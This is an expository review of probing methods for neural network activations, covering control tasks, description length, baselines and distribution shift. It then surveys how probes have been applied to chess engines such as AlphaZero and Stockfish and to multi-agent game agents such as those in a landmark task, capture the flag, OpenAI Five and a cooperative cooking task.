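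A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage in tagging is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of tagging accuracy.

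Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between "the activations contain the structure" and "the probe has learned the task" a "false dichotomy". Any probe's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They proposed comparing the activations with a version stripped of context, using the strongest probe available for each. On parts of speech, BERT's activations did better than the context-free version in only five of eleven languages. The objection is correct if the goal is to measure total information. But by the data-processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a concept than the network's input does, so the total is uninteresting when the input is known. Limiting the probe still makes sense for measuring how easily a concept can be read from the activations.

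*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Activations that identify each word clearly make any labelling of words easier to learn, including a random one, so success on random labels doesn't have to come from the probe alone. Measuring selectivity relies on the assumption that it does. In this study, the probe that looked least selective on a control task looked most selective by another test.

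A game has no vocabulary for a probe to memorize, so the researcher has to decide what else it might be memorizing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a useful example. Its probes separate successful from failed states in language models' reasoning. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might just be learning position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often states at each position succeed. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the curve for one model and 0.263 for the other.

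For a cook, "position" could mean the time step or the cook's role. If we shuffle the labels for "my partner holds a dish" among episodes at step 40, a probe can learn only how often the partner holds a dish at that step. For a quantity such as distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses 1 minus the ratio of the error on the real labels to the error on shuffled ones.

### Description length

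Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ categories. Both sides then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

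$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(c_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe fitted to those $t_i$ labels. If the concept is easy to read, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

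On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones. Encoding the real labels took 96 kilobits, while encoding the random ones took 515. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still needed a longer code. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, probes on trained and untrained networks had similar accuracies, 97.8% and 95.7%, but the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

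The method still requires someone to choose which family of probes the sender may use, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. In recordings of play, each block should consist of whole episodes, for the same reason that the test set should. Otherwise almost any slowly changing concept would look easy to read.

### What to compare a score with

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and recommends setting lower and upper bounds to judge it. He concludes that probes can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but can hardly support absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

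Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this advice into a formula. The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the best $R^2$ anyone could get from a declared set of simple inputs. The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the best possible from everything the network received. The normalized score is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

For a cook, the simple inputs might be the time step, its position and what it is holding, while the ceiling would come from the whole history. The ceiling usually has to be estimated, and too low an estimate makes the network look better than it is.

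Garg reanalysed a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74. A baseline based on who had placed each disc, without the rule that discs flip colour, scored 0.80. The probe's score therefore gave no reason to think the network kept track of flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a baseline of 0.81, which is good evidence that the network did keep track of flips.

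Subtracting a baseline can also hide information that the activations contain. Suppose a cook's memory encodes the partner's position only when the partner is out of view. If the partner is usually visible, the memory will score worse than the raw observation, even though it contains exactly what the observation lacks. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing handles this case by giving one probe the observation and the activations together, and another the observation alone. The difference between their scores is what the activations contribute. Using this method on language models, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information missing from the input layer survives into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

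None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the concept. Belinkov reports an experiment in which the probed property had the same value throughout the model's training data, so it could not have helped with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

Pálsson and Björnsson used chess to test how well decoding scores track a concept's importance. They removed one concept at a time from an engine's training positions and measured how much weaker the engine became. Having the only pair of bishops and having the only pair of knights were almost equally decodable, but removing the bishop concept lowered the engine's Elo rating by 21.7 points, while removing the knight concept lowered it by 10.0. Across six concepts, the accuracy of a nonlinear probe had a correlation of 0.73 with importance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they subtracted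 the probe's accuracy on the engine trained without the concept. Six concepts is a small sample, and retraining an engine for each one takes a lot of compute. Showing directly that a policy uses a concept requires intervening on its activations.

### When the data change

A probe fitted to an agent's activations with one partner may fail with another. Most of the recent evidence on such shifts comes from language models. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on increasingly different data. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one model's short answers, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after a mild shift, and between 0.26 and 0.35 after larger ones. A probe on the top layer scored 0.54 on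 familiar data but fell below chance under two of the larger shifts. Scores on familiar data were a poor guide to which probe would still work on shifted data.

The relation between the activations and correctness had changed, but the information was still present, since probes fitted separately to each dataset could still do well. Garg describes a case where a score fell because there was less to infer from the new data. Small networks learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and under shifted data a probe's $R^2$ dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

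In a kitchen task, a probe that reads information about the partner from a cook's activations may score lower with a new partner for two reasons. If the new partner works out of sight, the cook has less information about it, which lowers the best score any probe could reach. If the new partner brings the cook into unfamiliar situations, the cook's activations may encode the partner differently. Fitting a new probe to recordings with the new partner, and estimating the best possible score from the cook's history, would help distinguish these explanations.

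Some probes still work when the data shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for errors in which a language model attaches a fact to the wrong entity. Without refitting, the probes kept their advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. With two shifts at once, they kept it in five of the six. The size and kind of shift evidently matter, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long inputs and conversations with many turns are especially hard.

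The labels for concepts about behaviour also shift. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed a puzzle-solving, box-pushing agent for concepts that depend on its own behaviour. The researchers had to collect new data for every checkpoint because the same position could get a different label once the agent had changed. The label for "where my partner will go next" depends on the partner in the same way. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for more use of post-hoc methods on groups of agents, but also ask for tests outside the training distribution and for modest claims.

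### False results that come from other agents

When several agents share an environment, a probe has more ways to predict correctly for the wrong reason. The simplest is a fixed role, as with the agent that nearly always took the same landmark. A less obvious one is a partner that behaves the same way in every episode. If the partner always reaches the dish dispenser at step 12, its position can be predicted from the time step. A cook whose memory encodes the time step, or whose own routine is equally regular, will then seem to track its partner. The shuffle within time steps exposes this, as does a baseline that includes the time step.

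Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. Suppose the soup is ready in half of the recorded steps, and the partner holds a dish in 90% of those steps and 10% of the others. A probe can then predict "my partner holds a dish" with 90% accuracy from activations that encode only "the soup is ready". Balanced accuracy is also 90%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The untrained-network control may not help either, because training may have made the state of the soup easier to decode. Researchers can detect the problem by scoring the probe only on the 10% of steps where the soup is ready but the partner holds no dish, or the partner holds a dish but the soup isn't ready. This probe would get all of those steps wrong. If such steps are too rare, researchers can create them by placing the cooks in chosen states, or can add the state of the soup to the baseline in conditional probing.

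Shared observations can make one agent's activations look like a model of another agent. When both cooks see the whole kitchen, a full pot affects both networks, and the first cook's activations may predict the second cook's next move for that reason alone. The effect should be stronger if the cooks share weights, because the network may compute much the same plan for both. Recording partners that respond differently to the same pot helps, because a probe that relies only on information about the scene will give the same prediction for all of them.

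Recordings with a single set of partners can hide all these problems, because the test episodes contain the same regularities as the training episodes. Holding out whole partners helps only if they behave differently from the rest, and ten partners trained by the same method may behave much alike.

### What a failed probe means

*Excess Separability* (2026) states that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked. Belinkov quotes several studies that mistakenly took a low score to mean the information was absent. In the two-bit example, a linear probe on $a$ and $b$ scores exactly 0 although they determine the concept completely. The information may also be in another layer, or in the memory rather than the policy's last layer. Or it may be encoded in different terms, as in the Othello network, where the right labels were "mine" and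 "theirs" rather than "black" and "white". A probe for a partner's position on the map could fail in the same way if the cook encodes that position relative to itself.

A probe can also fail because it has too few examples of a rare event or too strong a penalty on its weights. A researcher can check for these problems by probing the same layer for a similarly rare concept that the layer is known to encode, such as what the cook itself is holding. If that probe succeeds, and nonlinear probes for the partner's dish still fail at every layer, it becomes more plausible that the policy doesn't represent the partner's dish.

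Only the data-processing inequality can prove that a layer contains no information about what the partner holds. If the cook's history contains none, no layer can contain any, and a probe that seems to find some points to an error in the experiment.

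## What regression found in networks trained by self-play on board games

Chess avoids several of these problems. Both players see the whole board, there are large archives of recorded games, and chess engines already contain code that computes many human concepts. The best-known study of this kind is McGrath and colleagues' work on AlphaZero, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in revised form in 2022. Most earlier evidence of human concepts in neural networks came from networks trained on human data, such as labelled photographs. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have picked up human concepts by imitation.

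### AlphaZero's network and the list of concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network receives the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, its estimate of the game's outcome. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network alone. During training, AlphaZero plays itself with 800 search simulations per move, and the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and studied only the network, so their findings describe how it processes a position before any search.

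The 93 concepts they took from Stockfish 8 cover features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats, often in separate versions for each player or phase of the game. They used this old version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. Their own 116 concepts are mostly simpler, such as whether a player has doubled pawns or can capture the opponent's queen.

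### What, when and where

The researchers plotted each concept's decoding score by network layer and training checkpoint, in what they call "what-when-where plots". Every plot includes two of the controls described earlier, the raw input (layer zero) and the untrained network (training step zero). The third control, a probe for random numbers, scored zero everywhere.

In many of the plots, the score is low for the raw input and the untrained network, and it often stays low until about 32,000 training steps. After that it climbs quickly with depth and levels off around the tenth layer. For Stockfish's total score, which sums up the whole position, $R^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. Neither the board encoding nor the effect of random layers can explain an $R^2$ that high. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select moves or compute things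 that were not on their list of concepts.

Some concepts showed a different pattern. For example, the score for whether the opponent could checkmate in one move, if it were the opponent's turn, kept rising through the whole network. Computing this concept requires considering a move that nobody has played, so the researchers see this as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead inside the network itself.

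The scores for threats, material and imbalance (a comparison of piece combinations, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) peaked in an early layer and fell in later ones. For material, this fall appeared only after 100,000 training steps. The later layers may discard the information after using it, or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

A few concepts scored close to zero at every layer and checkpoint. Others scored low even at their best, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Pawn concepts were especially common among the low scorers. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their L1 penalty is the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

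The same penalty affects how to interpret some of the successes. Each player's piece total was easy to decode from the raw input, but the difference between the two totals became decodable under the penalty only with training. An unrestricted linear probe could have decoded the difference from the input too, because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Training added a compact encoding of the difference, which a probe can decode with few weights.

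The researchers trained AlphaZero again from different random weights to check whether the plots were specific to one network, and the second set of plots closely resembled the first. Preferences between moves varied much more. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence, while the other two gave between 86% and 89% to a different reply. Chess players consider both replies equally good. Concepts thus seem to become decodable in a fairly consistent order under this training method, but the method doesn't determine which of two good moves a particular network will choose.

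### What the probe got wrong

McGrath and colleagues also looked at where a good probe fails. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the final network and picked out the worst 0.05% of its errors on 30,000 test positions. In 12 of the positions with these errors, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

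The likely reason is that the two programs search differently. Stockfish looks further ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe had learned to predict Stockfish's score from activations that also reflected the threat to the queen, so its predictions differed from that score in these positions.

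This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking example. They still expect that most prediction errors are ordinary failures of the probe. But the approach requires few resources and can reveal that a network tracks something slightly different from the concept the researcher defined.

### From concepts to the value output

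To relate the concepts to the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues ran a separate regression, which predicts the value output from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w^\top c + b).$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept values computed from the position, not from activations, and $w$ holds one weight per concept. The function $\tanh$ keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The fit minimises the average absolute error over 100,000 positions, because minimising squared error had underestimated the value of the pieces. The researchers repeated the fit for each checkpoint to see how the weights changed.

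In one version, the only concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values in chess textbooks, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

Another regression used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In the 2022 version of the study, which averages over three training runs, material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 steps on, about when their decoding scores jumped. The preprint had described space as emerging late, so the exact order may not be reliable. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero. This fits the what-when-where plots, in which a probe could decode imbalance from early layers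 but not from the last one.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who co-wrote the study, compared games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought that the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the one at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. The 32,000-step network won all 100 games between the two. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account agrees well with the regressions, and he based it on how the networks played rather than on their activations.

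None of this shows that the concepts cause the network's evaluations. The researchers say that concept methods of this type capture correlation, not causation. Correlations between concepts can distort the results of both the value regression and a probe. If players with mobile pieces usually have other advantages, mobility can receive a large weight even if the network never computes it. This is hard to test by changing the position, because almost any change that removes one concept alters several others.

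### Smaller boards and an open copy

AlphaZero's weights are not public, and training a similar network is very expensive. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) used smaller boards to reduce the cost in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. They trained one agent on a 4×5 board with 25,000 games of self-play and another on a 6×6 board with 200,000, while AlphaZero used an estimated 44 million. No archive of human games exists for such small boards, so they generated positions from noisy games between their checkpoints. They probed for four concepts, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each.

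On the 4×5 board, material advantage became decodable first, then a threat to the opponent's queen, and then a threat of mate. Whether the player was in check remained hard to decode throughout, even though check severely limits the legal moves. The agent still drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on this board, so an agent can evidently play very well without a clear linear encoding of a concept that seems essential to a human player.

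On the 6×6 board, probes could decode material advantage and mate threats from the network's activations before the network was trained. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which copy one layer's activations to later layers.

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) is a closer replication, using Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains chess networks by self-play. Some of its networks have almost the same design as AlphaZero's. Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, plus random labels as a control, and report a "striking similarity" to the original plots. Check became decodable first, followed by threats to either player's queen. The researchers compared the plots by eye and could not match the two systems' checkpoints exactly, so the study replicates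 the general pattern rather than particular scores.

### A different kind of chess network

Stockfish switched to a neural network in version 12. This network is much smaller than AlphaZero's and evaluates positions without proposing moves. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared it with the hand-written evaluation function it had replaced, using 100,000 positions and linear probes on the input and the first hidden layer.

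All the concepts were easier to decode from the hidden layer than from the input, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The score for "winnable", which adjusts the evaluation for endgames that are hard to win, was more than four times as high from the hidden layer, while the score for "space" hardly changed. "Winnable" was also the second most important concept, after material, for predicting the network's output. Space contributed very little to those predictions.

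King safety was hard to decode, and it contributed much less to predictions of the network's output than to predictions of the hand-written score. Yet the network does take king safety into account. When the researchers examined positions where the output and the score disagreed about who was winning, the output often reflected attacks on the king more realistically. The network seems to assess the danger differently from Stockfish's old formula, in a way that a probe trained on that formula can't detect. All 13 hand-written concepts together explained less than half of the variation in the network's output.

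In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson tested the importance of six concepts to Stockfish's network. For each concept, they retrained the network without it and had that version play 9,000 games against the regular one. The table gives the loss in strength for each concept.

| Concept missing from the training positions | Drop in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
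| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers made up the last concept and expected it to be useless, which it was. Decoding scores for the queen and bishop concepts were noticeably lower on the handicapped networks. For the less important concepts, scores were about as high on a network whose training never included the concept as on the regular one. The probes for these concepts presumably relied on general information about the pieces, which any chess network has to keep. That would explain why, as described earlier, decoding scores tracked importance much better once the researchers subtracted the score on the handicapped network.

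Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that the method has its own weakness, because removing positions with one concept also removes other things that tend to occur in them. Behaviour did change as one would hope, at least for the bishops. The network trained without positions in which one player had a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop.

### Follow-ups since 2025

All these studies can find only the concepts that someone put on the list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a sparse direction $v$ in the activations that satisfied

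$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a worse one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They kept directions that helped another AI agent learn to play the relevant positions and that contained information missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions, and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. This is encouraging, although four players are a very small sample.

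*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters that plays without search and, unlike AlphaZero, did not learn by self-play. Probes of its early layers reached accuracies of up to about 85% for concepts such as pawn play in the centre, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%. The paper describes the later layers as increasingly "alien". In the AlphaZero study, however, several concepts also faded after an early peak, possibly because later layers had already used them, and the same could explain the drop here.

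The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and they conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. A probe trained and tested on Chess960 reached only 72.5%, so the drop can't be explained simply by the old probe no longer fitting. However, the Chess960 set had just 40 positions per concept, which may be too few to train a good probe, and the positions may also be harder to classify.

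Other recent work on chess networks has moved from decoding concepts to examining how the networks choose moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses Stockfish 8's concepts but fits no probes. It derives a probability for each move from every layer of a Leela network, then calculates how much those moves would raise or lower each concept's value on average. This measures which concepts the moves favour, but doesn't show whether the activations contain them.

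*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies how a 109-million-parameter Leela network looks ahead by replacing activations with those from an altered position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) disables parts of a network, and mentions similar work on a small chess network in which one component suppresses aimless knight moves. Such experiments can address causation, which the AlphaZero study left open.

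### From a chessboard to a kitchen

The chess network's input contains the whole position, so a perfect score is possible in principle for nearly all the concepts in the AlphaZero study. A cook with a limited view has to infer some of what its partner is doing from indirect signs, and the chess results provide very little evidence about whether networks learn to make and remember such inferences.

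Networks that learn board games from lists of moves come somewhat closer to a cook's situation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts that Othello-GPT, the Othello network discussed earlier, learned from 20 million game transcripts and never received the board. To encode the board, it must have combined information from many earlier moves, as a cook must combine earlier observations. The moves still determine the board completely, so Garg could set the highest possible score at exactly 1, whereas a cook's observations often leave several possibilities open.

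The other player is also simpler to model in chess than in a cooperative game. Most of the AlphaZero concepts about the opponent describe its pieces or its legal moves. The threat of mate, for instance, depends on what an opponent could do next, not on what a particular opponent is likely to do. The two players also have opposite goals, so a network that can find good moves for one side can find them for the other. In a cooperative game, a teammate may have habits that can't be inferred from skill at the game, such as always fetching dishes from the left.

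One group of concepts in the AlphaZero study does depend on another player's choice. These concepts record whether the next move in the recorded human game was a capture on a particular square. The position alone can't fully determine this, because two people might play differently from the same position. Most of the interesting concepts about a cook's partner also depend on the partner's choices.

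AlphaZero's training may also make look-ahead more likely than the training of cooking agents does. Its network learns to predict the results of a search that has already examined the opponent's replies, while many cooking agents learn from reward alone. Search targets may not be necessary, since Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network detects forks and mating attacks without learning to propose moves. But that network, like AlphaZero's, receives the full board as input.

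## What regression found in agents that share a world

As in chess, every agent in the landmark task of Matiisen and colleagues can see where everything is. But an agent's observation doesn't include where the other agents are heading, and the rules let each agent choose its own destination. The researchers wanted to know whether one agent's activations contain a forecast of another agent's choice.

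### Three agents and three landmarks

The three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. The team loses reward for collisions and for the distance between each landmark and the nearest agent, so the agents do best by taking one landmark each. An agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. It has no memory and doesn't observe the others' velocities.

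Each policy network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and its output sets the agent's acceleration. The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, a form of centralized training with decentralized execution. They then recorded 4,000 episodes and fitted a separate linear probe at each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark a given agent covered at the end of the episode.

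In the 2018 preprint, probes on the first hidden layer predicted another agent's landmark with 50–70% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. In the 2023 journal version, which uses four-fold cross-validation instead of a single test set, Matiisen and colleagues report 55–80%. The other findings are similar in both versions. Accuracy rose during the episode, and an agent's activations generally predicted its own landmark better than another agent's. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate than those on the first, presumably because the second layer is more involved in choosing the next movement. Probes on the observation and on the agent's actions stayed close to chance.

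The result for the observation is less informative than it looks, because by the last step the other agent is sitting on its landmark and the observation practically contains the answer. A linear probe can't extract it because "the landmark closest to that agent" is not a weighted sum of coordinates. The first layer evidently turns the positions into something a linear probe can use. Random units can do this too, as in the two-bit example, and the researchers did not probe an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training.

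It is also unclear how much the activations contain beyond which landmark is nearest to each agent. The probes beat chance at the first step, and the researchers suggest that assuming each agent goes to the closest landmark would explain this. They didn't score that rule by itself, which would have been a useful baseline. The network has no memory and receives no velocities, so it can only predict another agent's destination from current positions. Matiisen and colleagues accept that this is a simple kind of intention reading, but regard it as a building block for more complex kinds.

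Even at the last step, accuracy was well below 100%. The researchers say this is because an agent only needs to predict whether its target landmark will be free, not which landmark each of the other agents will go to.

### Agents with favourite landmarks

All these scores come from agents trained with a modified method. With ordinary training, each agent tended to take one particular landmark. The table shows how often each agent took each landmark for one training run, counting only the 48% of episodes in which the team covered all three. It also shows the results of a second test, described below.

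| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 took this landmark | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 2 took this landmark | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 3 took this landmark | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Team succeeded when only this one was left for agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Team succeeded when only this one was left for agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Team succeeded when only this one was left for agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

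Always naming the agent's favourite would therefore be right 74%, 75% and 99% of the time, better than most of the scores reported above.

Shuffling the agents in every training episode, the remedy mentioned earlier, works because their order determines where each agent's coordinates appear in the others' observations. If the same partner always appears in the same place, a network can learn, without using the partner's position, that this partner goes to landmark 3. Shuffling makes that impossible, but slight preferences remained, which is probably why the probes on observations and actions scored a little above chance in the journal version.

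For the second test, the researchers paired one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who insists on always sitting in the same spot. Each Sheldon agent goes straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving one for the trained agent. When the remaining landmark was the trained agent's favourite, the team did better than it did with the agent's usual partners, because the Sheldon agents are very reliable. When it was the least favourite, the team almost always failed. Agent 3 could see its partners heading for landmarks 2 and 3, yet it failed to cover landmark 1 in 95% of episodes, so it rarely acted on whatever its activations contained about their destinations.

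The researchers compared four training methods, with five runs each. The table gives the share of episodes in which the team covered every landmark.

| Training method | With partners from the same run | With fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several policies for each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

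The agents still developed favourites even when each was trained with several policies to make it more adaptable. The shuffled agents did about equally well with familiar and new partners, so they seem to respond more to where the others are actually going. This makes them the right agents to probe, though the test measured only their success, not whether the probes still worked with new partners.

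### Players with a flag to capture

In the capture-the-flag study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, agents had to find out much more for themselves. They played in teams of two on randomly generated maps and saw only a first-person image. Each team tried to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players could tag opponents to send them home. The study appeared in *Science* in 2019 (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*).

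The researchers fitted logistic regression probes to the agent's recurrent memory in 4.5 million game situations. The 200 features they tested were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether it had recently seen its teammate, and whether it would soon reach the other team's base. They said the agent knew a feature if a probe could decode it with "sufficient accuracy", but this definition has no fixed threshold, so the scores matter more than the number of features the agent "knows". The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an area under the curve of 91% for the main agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play. The two agents also differed in their memory and reward systems, so the gap can't be attributed to any single difference.

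The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the main agent and several checkpoints from its roughly 450,000 training games. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. This order fits the agent's rewards, which at first heavily weighted picking up the flag and later gave more weight to tagging.

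Some facts ended up in a single unit. For example, one unit was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games, this information was spread over many units, but by around 200,000 games one unit was enough. A unit counted as "distinctly selective" if a single cut-off on its activation classified more than 97% of time steps correctly. The main agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two.

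There are simpler explanations for these results than the agent having learned to keep track of its teammate. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so some of these facts may have been visible in the image. The study has no control probe on the raw pixels, and one would be hard to interpret because a linear probe can't extract the flags' status from a display. The agent could also earn reward when its teammate picked up the flag, and part of its training was to predict rewards. A unit for "my teammate has the flag" is useful for that prediction, whether or not the agent coordinates with its teammate.

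The questions about the future are also easier than they sound. They covered five points in time, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after. The agents received 15 observations per second, so even if each frame is one observation, the last point is only about 1.3 seconds ahead. A player who will be in the opponent's base by then is probably already close to it.

### Plans a minute ahead

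*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* examined predictions much further ahead. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's buildings, and a game lasts about 40 minutes. Each player in OpenAI Five had a recurrent network, and the researchers trained small nonlinear networks to predict events from its memory, such as the team destroying a tower or the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings.

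The label had to express how soon an event would happen. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event is about to occur and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

The network took about 7.5 steps per second, so the label is about 0.61 when the event is a minute away and 0.37 when it is two minutes away. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so the true label often depends on what happens after the slice ends. The researchers replaced the unknown label at the end of a slice with the probe's current prediction, much as a critic's estimates replace future rewards in reinforcement learning.

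On 1,000 self-play games, the probes' F1 scores for the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000 of the network, while scores for the enemy's objectives were still improving at version 56,000. In a match against the world champions, OG, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In another game, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy came to defend the tower. The researchers see this as evidence that the agents plan 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

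The only comparison was between versions of the network, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. Five players walking towards a tower will probably attack it, and a nonlinear probe could learn this from their positions even if the memory held no plan. Fitting the same probes to the raw observations would have tested this. The rising scores are also hard to interpret if each version was scored on its own games, since better players may be more predictable. The opponents in self-play are the same network or an earlier version of it, so a probe for the enemy's objectives could be using information about what the agent would do in the enemy's place rather than a model of the enemy.

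Both studies followed one kind of agent through training. Poupart and colleagues call interpretability in this field "anecdotal" and propose fitting linear probes to every agent in a group during training, to track when capabilities appear and disappear. In the landmark task, this could show when the agents' favourites emerge.

### How good is my partner at serving soup?

Mon-Williams and colleagues probed a cook agent's memory for its partner's speed. The cook had an extra action that let it choose whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup, so it could make more soup if it found out which task suited the partner.

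At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the cook saw more of its partner. The cook tended to give partners the task they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the cook assigned the new partner mostly to its better task.

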